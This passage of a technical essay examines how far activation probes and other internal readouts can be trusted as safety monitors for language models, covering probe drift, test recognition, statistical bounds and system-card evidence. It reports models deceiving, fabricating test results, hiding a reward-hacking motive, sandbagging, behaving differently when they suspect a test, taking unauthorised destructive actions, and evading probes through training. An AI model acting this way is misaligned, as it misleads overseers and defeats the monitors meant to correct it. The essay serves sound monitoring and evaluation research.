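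The frozen probe's average score on harmful replies fell to the harmless side of its threshold, so it stopped flagging them, but the models went on complying with harmful requests. The updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from the original, and with them the training did reduce harmful replies. After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to every model:

| Treatment of the linear probe during training | Fresh probe's AUROC, Mistral | Fresh probe's AUROC, Llama |
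|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The information was still there in every case, including the one where the frozen probe had stopped detecting it. Part of the 90-degree difference could come from the fitting, since equally accurate probes can point in different directions. Retraining the probe several times on the unchanged model would show how large that part is. This uncertainty doesn't affect the finding that the frozen probe stopped detecting the information, because the researchers measured its scores directly.

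Training data also limits what a fresh probe can detect. In a parallel experiment on honesty in Qwen3 14B, fresh probes scored at least 0.98 on examples like their training data, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on a separate test of honesty under pressure. The original model's probe scored 0.73 on that test, so scores were already low before the model was trained further.

### When to refit

To choose between the repairs, a developer can first measure the frozen probe. If its AUROC has held steady and only the false-positive rate has changed, a new threshold is enough. If AUROC has fallen but a newly trained probe does well, the representation has drifted, and the developer should realign or refit the old probe, then set a new threshold. If the new probe also does badly, refitting the same kind of probe will not help. The model may have lost the information, or may now represent it at another layer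 or in a form that the probe cannot read.

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Quantization | False-positive rate on stored harmless prompts, with a spot check on labelled bad cases |
| Fine-tuning or a new checkpoint | False-positive rate, miss rate and the AUROC of a fresh probe |
| A different model | The same three, for each property separately |
| A new kind of conversation | Scores of true and false answers on the conversation's own topic, at several points in it |

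After any change to the weights, a claim that the model uses the readout also needs new steering and removal tests. A developer who steers the model during long conversations should repeat the steering tests in long conversations too, even if the weights have not changed.

Refitting helps less when the context changes. The opposite-day refit covered the context that Lampinen and colleagues had included, but the scores still reversed in the next two conversations. A probe refitted on role-play and arguments should therefore be tested on kinds of conversation that its training data left out. Until it passes, the claim should not extend to them.

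The labels may need replacing too. Duan could reuse the old labels because they describe whether a prompt is harmful, which doesn't depend on the model. But a label such as "the model cheats on this task" describes the behaviour of one checkpoint. If fine-tuning has stopped the cheating on half of the tasks, a probe refitted to the old labels would learn to predict what the previous version did. So the developer has to run the new model on the tasks and label its behaviour again, which takes far more work than refitting the probe.

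## Look for causes of behaviour that the readouts leave out

A probe can pass all the earlier checks and still miss harmful cases, because something it does not read can also produce the behaviour. In the two-feature example, the probe read h1 without error, but the risk in the quiet cases depended entirely on h2, which it did not read. In a real model, h2 could be a random draw made after the reading, a concept nobody trained a probe for, information the probe's formula cannot extract, or a fact about the model's situation.

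### Chance and later tokens

A readout taken before a model starts writing can determine at most the probability of a sampled behaviour, because tokens are sampled at random afterwards and each one changes the activations that follow. This limit matters because many prompts lead to different behaviour from one sample to the next. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It covered six yes-or-no behaviours, such as complying with a harmful request or siding with a user who was in the wrong, with ten responses sampled per prompt. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes. The true shares are probably higher, since a behaviour with a probability of 5% fails to appear in ten samples about 60%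 of the time.

To find out when the outcome was settled, they cut responses off after each sentence, had the model complete them repeatedly, and recorded how often the behaviour followed. In one example, a model complied with a harmful request in 70% of completions if its first sentence began "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% if it began "Alright, so I need to". The size of the gap is uncertain because they chose this example as an illustration and each figure comes from at most 30 completions. But both openings followed the same prompt, so the prompt's activations were identical and no readout of them could have distinguished the two cases.

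Kortukov and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict these probabilities from the activation at the end of each sentence, using 100 prompts for training and 100 others for testing. The average error was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the three multiple-choice behaviours and mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 for the three with free-form answers. In 64–91% of cases, the probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Some of the error comes from noise in the labels. If the true probability is 0.5 and the label is the share of ten completions that show the behaviour, even a perfect prediction differs from the label by 0.12 on average. The labels are less noisy near 0 or 1, but an average error of 0.1 is still too large to distinguish a prompt with a 5% chance of harm from one with a 0.1% chance.

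A probe trained only on activations from the final answers predicted the outcome much worse while the model was still reasoning, though the difference shrank towards the end of the reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent upcoming behaviour differently from behaviour they have already shown. Another possible reason is that this probe was never trained on activations from the reasoning, and probes often transfer poorly to unfamiliar data. In either case, a probe that recognises finished misbehaviour may give little early warning of it.

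Some decisions are easier to predict. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool or respond without one. They used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, whose prompts describe the available tools. A linear probe on the activation just before the first reasoning token predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end.

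The early prediction agreed with the prediction at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, either the model changed course while reasoning or the early probe was wrong from the start. Running each prompt many times would help separate these explanations, because a prompt that always leads to the action the probe did not predict points to a probe error. Comparing the probe with a text classifier would also be useful, since the right choice depends heavily on whether the prompt offers a suitable tool.

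They also steered the models along the difference between the mean activation before a tool call and the mean activation when no call followed. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the action. Each figure is based on 100 held-out prompts.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
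| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool set the volume. The model explained without steering that it could not play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the actions.

Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the models encode the choice before they reason about it. But the researchers applied pushes at least 12 times as large as the difference between the two groups' averages, throughout the prompt and the reasoning. The flips show that the direction can affect the choice, but not that the choice was already fixed when the reasoning began. With reasoning switched off, the same push changed only 18–29% of Qwen's actions, which suggests that part of the effect works through the reasoning.

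A more general approach is to forecast the answer's activations and apply existing probes to the forecast. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) sampled four answers from Qwen3.5-9B to each of 500,000 chat prompts and averaged the activations over each answer's tokens. They trained separate networks to predict the mean of these four averages from the prompt's activations. On new prompts from the same source, a linear map explained 78% of the variation between prompts, and nonlinear networks that used the whole prompt explained up to 88%. When the prompt was summarised in 32 segments, the best network explained 87% on the original source, but 73% on prompts known to elicit odd behaviour and 68% on an instruction-following test.

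These are forecasts of an average over answers, so they do not predict which answer the model will give. He and Jiralerspong also forecast the spread of answers to each prompt. On the original source, one method ranked prompts by how much their answers varied, with a correlation of 0.83, but the forecast variance was 1.3 to 2 times the observed variance. Probes for four groups of behaviours, including deception and self-harm, did better when applied to the forecast average than when applied directly to the prompt's activations, though some gains were small.

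Another result suggests that much of the forecast depends on the prompt's content. Activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, predicted the answers of Qwen3.5 and of Google's Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations did. The forecasting network can learn from the training examples how the target model usually answers, so it may need little more than a good description of the prompt. This makes it less likely to detect when the target model is in an unusual state.

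Researchers can sample the same prompt many times to check how much the behaviour still depends on chance after an early readout. Repeating the readout after every sentence reduces this uncertainty, but the warning then comes later. Kortukov and colleagues also used their predictions to intervene. At each step, they sampled ten candidate sentences and kept the one that a probe rated least likely to lead to the behaviour. For one model, this reduced compliance with harmful requests from 70% to 29%. Much of the behaviour can therefore remain even when researchers repeat the readout and intervene at each step.

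### A concept nobody probed

A readout for lying covers only statements that the model represents as false. Suppose a customer asks whether a used car is reliable, and a sales agent replies that it passed its last inspection but leaves out that the engine failed a week later. The reply is true but misleading, so a probe trained on true and false statements may have nothing to detect. The probe may also miss harm that an agent does not represent as wrong, such as deleting a customer's only records because it mistakes them for duplicates. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, reports that probes detected one model over 95% of the time but almost never detected another that behaved in nearly the same way.

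If the readouts leave out a cause of harmful behaviour, researchers can find harmful cases in which no readout responds, but only if they label cases by outcome. If a test set contains only lies and honest answers, they won't find out whether the readouts miss answers that are true but misleading. A developer can instead list harmful outcomes, collect examples of each, and check whether any readout responds to them.

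A developer can also measure how much of another concept's probe lies in the directions covered by the existing probes, as Lee and Kondor did when they compared a privacy probe with their set of eight. For sexually explicit content, the covered share was 2.0%, and restricting the probe to that share lowered its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.76 after transfer to a smaller model. For overall harmfulness, the share was 12.4%, and the AUROC fell only from 0.77 to 0.76. The same eight probes can therefore miss much of one concept but little of another. However, this comparison requires a probe for the missing concept, so someone must already have thought of it.

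Methods that do not use labels can suggest concepts that nobody thought of. One such method is the natural language autoencoder, developed at Anthropic by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a description of up to 500 tokens, and the second must recreate the activation from that description alone. After initial training on summaries of text, the pair is trained with reinforcement learning to make the recreated activation closely match the original.

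This method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, a problem that no one is likely to have had a probe for in advance. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any and before the message contained an obvious cue, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

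They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers and to conceal this motive. The motive caused many odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, an automated auditor without access to the training data found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the descriptions and less than 3% without them. Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text revealed individual habits, but not the motive behind them.

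Even with the descriptions, the auditor failed in most attempts. The descriptions also contain false claims about the text, such as quotations that do not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more often right if they recurred at several nearby tokens. They could check these patterns only for claims about the text, because nobody can directly verify a claim about what the model believes. The method also takes too much computation to run on every token of a long conversation, so it is better suited to finding a concept worth probing than to monitoring. Once someone has trained a probe for the concept, they can measure its error rate in the usual way.

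### Information in a form the probe cannot read

A readout may target the right concept and still miss it because the evidence is spread over several activations. Suppose an agent runs a test and later reports the result. Let T be +1 if the test passed and −1 if it failed, and let R be +1 if the agent reports success and −1 if it reports failure. The report is false when T and R differ. A linear probe on the two values gives

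score = aT + bR + c.

The two false reports, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have an average score of c, as do the two accurate reports, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). So no choice of a, b and c can score both false reports above both accurate ones, but the product TR separates them perfectly.

Lee and Kondor measured this effect on a grammatical task with the same structure, deciding whether a subject and a verb agree in number. They trained 30 linear probes on individual tokens in three small Pythia language models and recorded all 30 scores for the subject and for the verb. They compared three ways of combining the 60 scores: a weighted sum, a degree-2 probe built around a product of two weighted sums, and a method that could use every product of two scores.

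| Model | Weighted sum | Product of two weighted sums | All products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |

The single product's AUROC was 0.168 to 0.200 higher than the weighted sum's. The rule with all products can express everything the single product can, but it did worse because it overfitted the training data. A more flexible probe can therefore miss a relationship that a simpler one finds. The single product's advantage over the weighted sum may shrink at later layers if the model multiplies the two values itself and stores the result in one activation, where a linear probe could read it.

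The results on forecasting answers show that information can also be spread over a whole prompt. On the test of following instructions, a nonlinear network explained 54% of the variation in the average answers when given only the last activation, and 72% when given all the prompt's activations. But linear maps worked best with the last activation alone, and with few training prompts a linear map did better than the nonlinear networks. Reading more activations helps only if the probe can combine them and has enough data to learn how.

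Nonlinear probes do not always help much. Kortukov and colleagues found that small neural networks predicted future behaviour only slightly better than linear probes did from the same activations. The choice of layer can matter more. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned flaws in the scoring system, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the specific habits. Researchers can check for such omissions by comparing their probe with others that read several tokens and layers, testing them all on kinds of cases that none were trained on. If one of the others does clearly better, the original probe is missing information that the activations contain.

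Sparse autoencoders can lose information in another way. Written in full, the sum of features that approximates an activation has an extra term:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + ε.

The reconstruction error ε is the part of an activation that the features do not account for. Two activations can have the same feature strengths but different values of ε. Later layers receive the whole activation, so this difference can affect what they compute even though the feature strengths do not show it.

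Researchers usually summarise the error as the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, but this average is a poor measure of how well an autoencoder captures rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one activation in 1,000 and adds a vector as long as the typical distance between an activation and the mean activation. An autoencoder with no feature for this concept can still explain 99.9% of the variance, so training puts little pressure on it to learn one. It could easily lack a feature for a rare form of misbehaviour for the same reason.

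The natural language autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations, so the descriptions miss 20–40% of it. Some of this may be irrelevant to the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers can replace the activation with its reconstruction and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also train a probe on the reconstruction error ε alone. If the probe predicts the property, the features leave out something relevant. Researchers can then add the probe to the readouts or retrain the autoencoder on data with more examples of the property.

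### Tools and other agents

An agent's behaviour also depends on what happens after the reading. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer more than on the tool's. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model wrote its answer, so the researchers interpreted these references as a sign that it had noticed the mismatch, rather than as a plan to deceive.

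If the tool had worked, the same model could have written the same text up to the tool's reply, and reporting 491 would have been accurate. Its activations before the reply would have been identical in both runs, so no readout of them could show whether the report would misrepresent the tool's result. A readout taken after the reply could show this if the probe compares the reply with the report.

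When a system has several agents, the harm may come from their combined actions. Suppose one agent compiles a list of a company's employees and another writes convincing messages about an urgent payment. Each task can be legitimate, and the probes on each agent may stay below their alert thresholds, but the outputs together could be used for fraud. A developer would have to label the outcome of the whole system and look for harm in runs where no probe crossed its threshold. A monitor would also need to combine information from the agents, because lowering the thresholds on separate probes would mostly flag innocent lists and messages.

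The harm an agent does also depends on its permissions. An agent that tries to delete a database does no damage in a test environment where it has no access, but a great deal where it has access. Its readouts can be the same in both cases if nothing in its context mentions the permission. A claim about harm therefore has to state which tools and permissions it covers, and researchers have to test the combinations that users will have.

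### Whether the model takes the situation for a test

Safety tests are informative only if the model behaves in them roughly as it would in use. A model that recognises the test may behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues' main probe for detecting this recognition came from the activations at "yes" and "no" answers to questions about whether the model was being tested. It separated descriptions of tests from descriptions of real use with an AUROC of 0.82. A random direction scored 0.52, prompt length 0.58 and the number of special characters 0.60.

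They then applied the probe to prompts from four datasets designed to test deception. It classified these shares of the prompts as test-like:

| Dataset | Classified as test-like |
|---|---|
| AI Liar | 37% |
| Role-playing | 81% |
| Sandbagging | 94% |
| Insider trading | 100% |

These shares may partly reflect the format of the prompts. The probe also flagged some maths questions from real users, and more structured prompts tended to score as tests. The model may not treat a prompt as a test just because it resembles one.

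The experiment in which they told the model to underperform gives better evidence that the apparent situation can affect behaviour. The instruction lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a line to the prompt about being deployed restored 83% of the lost accuracy, bringing it to about 51%. The questions were the same, so a readout of their subject alone could not predict whether the model would underperform.

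Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each one. Another model classified whether each description referred to a test, and they counted a transcript if at least one did. Its classifications matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. By this measure, Opus 4.6 recognised the test in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested.

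Anthropic reports that, in a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised the test in 16% of cases, though it never said so. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. In one transcript from a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model did not say that it suspected a test, but a description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

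The researchers had no direct way to check what the model believed, so they varied things that should affect its beliefs. Steering the model towards recognising tests raised the measured rate in all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. One chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

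These results support using the measure to compare conditions. The percentages themselves are less meaningful because they depend on the number of tokens. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of descriptions independently, about 4.9% of transcripts would count as recognising a test. This is close to the 4% the researchers found in real coding sessions, though both sessions behind that figure were about designing tests. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail evaluation, it found less recognition than appeared openly in the model's responses, probably because the 50 tokens covered little of each long response. Some descriptions may reflect only that a task looks like a familiar benchmark, and the describing model could add its own inferences.

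A toy experiment shows how an unspoken belief about grading can affect an answer. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd one. The researchers then took a description of the model's activation at that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

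### Why readouts validated in tests may mislead in use

Suppose that when a probe flags nothing, a model misbehaves in 10% of cases if it does not think it is being tested, and never if it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, researchers will find misbehaviour in only 1% of the unflagged test cases. If it mistakes 1% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 9.9% of the unflagged cases in use. The risk is almost ten times as high in use, even though the model and the readouts are the same. Running a larger test of the same kind would only make the estimate of 1% more precise.

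The probe's alarms may also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Nguyen and colleagues found that prewritten conversations in which a model acted deceptively tended to look more test-like than honest ones, though they say this needs more investigation. A deception probe trained on such conversations could learn to respond partly to signs of a test. It would then score well in evaluations but fail to flag deception in real use, where those signs are absent.

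Adding a readout for test recognition would help if researchers could measure error rates separately for cases the model takes for tests and cases it does not. But a readout with an AUROC of 0.82 would put many cases in the wrong group. More realistic prompts and steering the model away from recognising tests can also produce test cases closer to real use, but steering may change other behaviour. Researchers therefore need some labelled cases from actual use as a check. Collecting these takes a lot of work because misbehaviour may be rare in actual use, and reviewing only the cases the probe flags would miss the unflagged cases where test recognition matters.

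### Search for counterexample pairs

These omissions all have the same consequence, which is that two cases can share every readout and differ in behaviour. Researchers can look for such counterexample pairs directly, without knowing what the readouts leave out:

1. Collect varied cases from the domain, record all the readouts, and label the behaviour without using those readouts.
2. Choose how close two scores must be to count as equal, based on the precision at which the monitor will use them.
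3. For each case, find others that match on every readout, and compare their behaviour.
4. Run the pairs that differ again, and look for what distinguishes them.

If matches are chosen at random, the search also gives limits on e*, the lowest error any rule can reach. Draw a case at random from the domain, then draw another at random from those with the same readouts. If a share p of the cases with those readouts are positive, the two differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Let d be the average of this probability over the domain. Writing m for the smaller of p and 1 − p, the probability is 2m(1 − m). Since m is at most one half, this lies between m and 2m. Averaging gives

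d/2 ≤ e* ≤ d.

If 4% of randomly matched pairs differ in behaviour, then e* is between 2% and 4%. The lower limit is especially useful because a detector's error rate gives only an upper limit on e*. But the lower limit requires exact matches. With many readouts, even close matches are scarce, and a small difference in scores may explain why a pair behaves differently. To check for this, researchers can tighten the matching and see whether the share of differing pairs falls.

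Random matching can still miss rare combinations, so it helps to construct some pairs deliberately:

| Suspected omission | Keep the same | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The prompt | The random numbers used for sampling |
| Unprobed concept | The facts and the question | A full answer to one that is true but misleading |
| Unreadable information | The probe scores | The activation along directions invisible to the probes |
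| Circumstances | The task | The tool's result, the permissions or the signs of a test |

Changing the text can change the readouts too, so researchers should keep only the pairs whose scores still match. For the third row, searching recorded activations for pairs that differ in the invisible directions is safer than editing an activation, because an edit might produce an activation that never occurs in the domain. Constructed pairs can refute a claim, but they do not give a fair estimate of d because they are not a random sample of the domain.

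The first row will often produce pairs immediately when the readouts come from the prompt alone. A claim about a tendency needs more than one run of each prompt. Suppose two prompts have matching readouts, and the model cheats in 30 of 50 runs on one and in 10 of 50 on the other. The difference of 40 percentage points is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the pair was chosen in advance. But among thousands of pairs, some will show large differences by chance. Researchers therefore need to rerun the pairs with the largest differences and judge them only on the new runs.

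Once a developer has confirmed that two cases have matching readouts but different behaviour, the next step is to find what distinguishes them. If they differ in a tool's reply, the developer can take another reading after the reply. If they differ in a concept that the readouts miss, the developer can train a probe for it or restrict the domain to cases where it does not arise. The developer then has to search for more such pairs among cases not used to make the change, because a readout designed to separate known pairs will usually separate them.

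## Decide how strong a claim the readouts support

After these checks, a developer has to turn the results into a sentence that other people can rely on. If they want to trust the model whenever its probes stay silent, the sentence should have this form:

For checkpoint M at the stated sampling settings, at most a share q of the quiet cases in domain D have property B, with 95% confidence.

The labels define B. Tests on unfamiliar prompts and long conversations set the limits of D, and the search for counterexample pairs may narrow D further. A random sample of labelled quiet cases gives q. The comparison with a text classifier determines whether the developer may also claim that the probe reveals something the text doesn't show, and the steering and removal tests determine whether the developer may claim that the model uses what the probe reads. Neither result changes q.

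Finding no counterexample pair doesn't show that the readouts determine B over D, because any sample leaves most of a large domain untested. So for real models, the claim will almost always be about a rate.

### Combining several readouts

Adding a readout can lower e*, the lowest error any rule can reach, but can never raise it, because the best rule need not use the new readout. A rule fitted to data, however, can get worse. Given 30 readouts of pure noise, a weighted sum with a threshold can separate any 31 labelled cases without error, yet it will do no better than chance on new ones. The effect was milder in Lee and Kondor's subject–verb test, where the rule with access to every product of two scores did worse than the rule with only one such product.

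How much a second probe helps depends on which cases it misses. Suppose two probes each miss 10% of bad cases, and an alarm from either is enough. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first does).

If two probes each miss 10% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, the fraction that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they share half of their misses, it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. Using both probes can also increase false alarms. If each flags 1% of harmless cases, together they can flag up to 2%, so a fair comparison would let a single probe flag 2% as well.

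Researchers can measure the overlap by counting the bad cases that both probes miss. With 200 labelled bad cases and a 10% miss rate for each probe, they should expect about 2 shared misses if the misses are independent and 10 if half of them overlap. Probes that read the same layer and were trained on the same data will probably share many misses, and even very different detectors may miss the same cases. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose missed 42.5% of disguised cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 20.7%. If an alarm from either one counted as a detection, the pair would miss 8.8% of these attacks if their misses were independent, but 20.7% if the probe missed everything that Flash missed.

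Kramár and colleagues ran Flash only on prompts with uncertain probe scores, which cost about a fiftieth as much as running it on every prompt. However, an attack that scores low enough on the probe never reaches Flash, so the system misses it even if Flash would have caught it. The researchers also report that their techniques don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. These attackers search for prompts that every detector misses, so measuring how often detectors miss the same ordinary attacks would underestimate how often they all miss an adaptive one.

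### What a run of clean cases proves

Suppose a developer draws n quiet cases at random from the domain, labels them, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate among quiet cases is q, the probability of this result is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nq).

If the failure rate among quiet cases is q, the chance of seeing no failures in a sample of n is about e^(−nq), which falls to 5% when nq is about 3. Any rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time, so a developer who sees none can put the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 cases with no failures, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures per million quiet cases. A limit of one per million would take about 3 million cases with no failures. One failure in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

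The bound assumes correct labels. If the labelling catches only 80% of failures, the bound for 3,000 cases becomes 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 1,250 per million. The bound also assumes independent cases. If researchers made the 3,000 cases by rewording 30 templates, and either all versions of a template fail or none do, they effectively have 30 cases, and the bound is about 10%.

When the domain changes, the old sample no longer represents it. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 clean cases were long conversations. Those 30 cases alone show only that the failure rate in long conversations is below about 10%. If half of the quiet cases later become long conversations, the overall failure rate could be about 5%, or 50,000 per million, without contradicting the test results.

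A new checkpoint poses a bigger problem because the developer has no labelled cases from it. Further training can change how often the model misbehaves, and drift in the activations can change which cases the probe doesn't flag. The old result may make a low failure rate seem plausible, but the 95% figure no longer applies.

### The weak and the strong hope

How low the failure rate must be depends on what the readout is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, auditors combine the detector with other evidence, so a moderate signal is enough, even if the detector responds to something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, the detector supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with a probability of at least 95%".

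There are reasons to pursue both the weak hope and the strong hope. We ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes, and a model could have a bad goal without knowing enough about it to confess even if it were honest. Both points favour the weak hope. But Cooney and colleagues also point out that the most dangerous models may need to know their goal in many contexts to pursue a coherent plan without getting caught. A single harmful action could be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, so evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect more harm. Cooney and colleagues focus on the strong hope, although their detectors fell far short of it.

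The two hopes also need different evidence. Researchers can test a tool for the weak hope by building models that do something harmful and checking whether the tool helps auditors catch them. For the strong hope, they have to show what the models believe.

### An argument about what a model believes

Cooney and colleagues sketch how someone might defend a strong claim, such as that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal to copy itself out of its developer's control. They use the format of a safety case, in which engineers break a claim about a system down into smaller claims, evidence and assumptions.

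The evidence comes from a game. A red team builds model organisms and collects transcripts, some of which contain lies. A blue team tries to find the lies without too many false alarms, which gives a miss rate for its detector. To apply this miss rate to the real model, the argument needs three premises:

- The red team's models really believe the opposite of what they say.
- The real model does not make its lies easier to detect when someone is evaluating the detector.
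- The red team makes lies at least as hard to detect as the training of a frontier model would.

The belief premise limits the red team to lies that it can verify. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies that leave a trace in the model's reasoning and 30% of those that don't. A red team that verifies beliefs by reading the reasoning will measure a miss rate of 10%. If half of the real model's lies leave no trace, the true miss rate is 40%. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. Researchers could verify the same organisms in two independent ways and check whether the detector catches a larger share of the lies verified both ways than of those verified only one way. If it does, the measured miss rate is probably too low for lies that neither method can verify.

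The premise about evaluation is largely untested. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of models that lie clumsily while someone evaluates a lie detector. They think the problem may be more tractable than other kinds of sandbagging, because the red team can automatically check whether a lie evaded the detector and use the results to train its models to evade it. A model trained this way is less able to lie clumsily on purpose. But the training might also change what the model believes, or remove the evidence of what it believes, which would undermine the belief premise.

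Red teams have far less computing power and data than frontier model developers. The 13 organisms in this study were not trained against the detectors, so its results don't yet support the training premise. Training against a probe can defeat it, as happened when the frozen probe for harmful replies stopped flagging them while the models kept complying with harmful requests. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the detector out of training, but training on other objectives could still accidentally weaken it.

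Even if all three premises hold, the number of models tested limits how strong a claim the readouts support. The sample size is the number of models, not answers, because whatever hides a goal in one answer may hide it in all of that model's answers. If a detector had identified all 13 organisms without a miss, the exact form of the 3/n bound would show only that it misses fewer than about 21% of models. Lowering that bound to under 5% would take 59 independent organisms, again without a miss. These 13 came from two closely related base models and seven types of behaviour, so they count as fewer than 13 independent organisms.

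We also have to combine the miss rate with a starting probability. Suppose the detector misses 21% of models with the goal and flags 1% of those without it. If we gave the model a 10% chance of having the goal before the test, and the detector doesn't flag it, that chance falls to about 2%. This meets the 95% standard, but mainly because we were already 90% sure the model didn't have the goal. If we started at 50%, the chance falls only to about 17%, which doesn't meet the standard. Two people who accept the same experiments can therefore disagree about whether the strong claim is justified, because they started with different probabilities.

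### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers' own safety reports mostly use readouts in the weaker way, most clearly when the readouts cast doubt on reassuring text. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's report that this model less often mentioned being tested than its predecessor did. Anthropic then warns that internal and external analysis undercut this improvement, because the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. A readout needs less accuracy for this purpose than for supporting a claim of safety, because some credible signs that a model recognises tests without saying so are enough to show that its silence is poor evidence of not recognising them.

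Readouts can also help interpret misbehaviour that is already visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This makes it less likely that the actions were innocent mistakes, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

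Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the method in more detail. An investigator based on Claude read transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model said or did. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. In some cases, the model apparently thought its environment was fake and that it had been given an opening for an unauthorised action, and it took the action. In others, it took a consequential step that nobody had requested while internally representing the user as having approved it.

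In one coding session, the model rewrote the computer opponent of a browser game and reported that its second version won decisively "in my runs". It had no tool for running code. The readout's descriptions at those words described the model as never having run the experiment and making up the result. The transcript alone proves that the report was false, and the readout adds evidence that the model knew it was false. That evidence needs a control, because the descriptions might reflect the absence of any test run in the preceding text rather than the model's awareness that there was none. Researchers could compare them with descriptions of the same sentence after a session in which the model had run the games.

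Anthropic concluded that the patterns matched those in earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. It also noted that its monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning and that all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. The analysis therefore can't give a failure rate for cases the monitoring didn't flag, and it describes a different checkpoint from the one Anthropic released. The investigator also belongs to the same family as the model it examined, so the two may share blind spots.

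A separate check for sandbagging used random samples of transcripts, but it relied on their text. A grader model read 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the 3/n bound, it would rate less than about 0.6% of similar chemical and biological transcripts and 1% of similar cybersecurity transcripts above 1. Sandbagging that the grader can't recognise could be more common.

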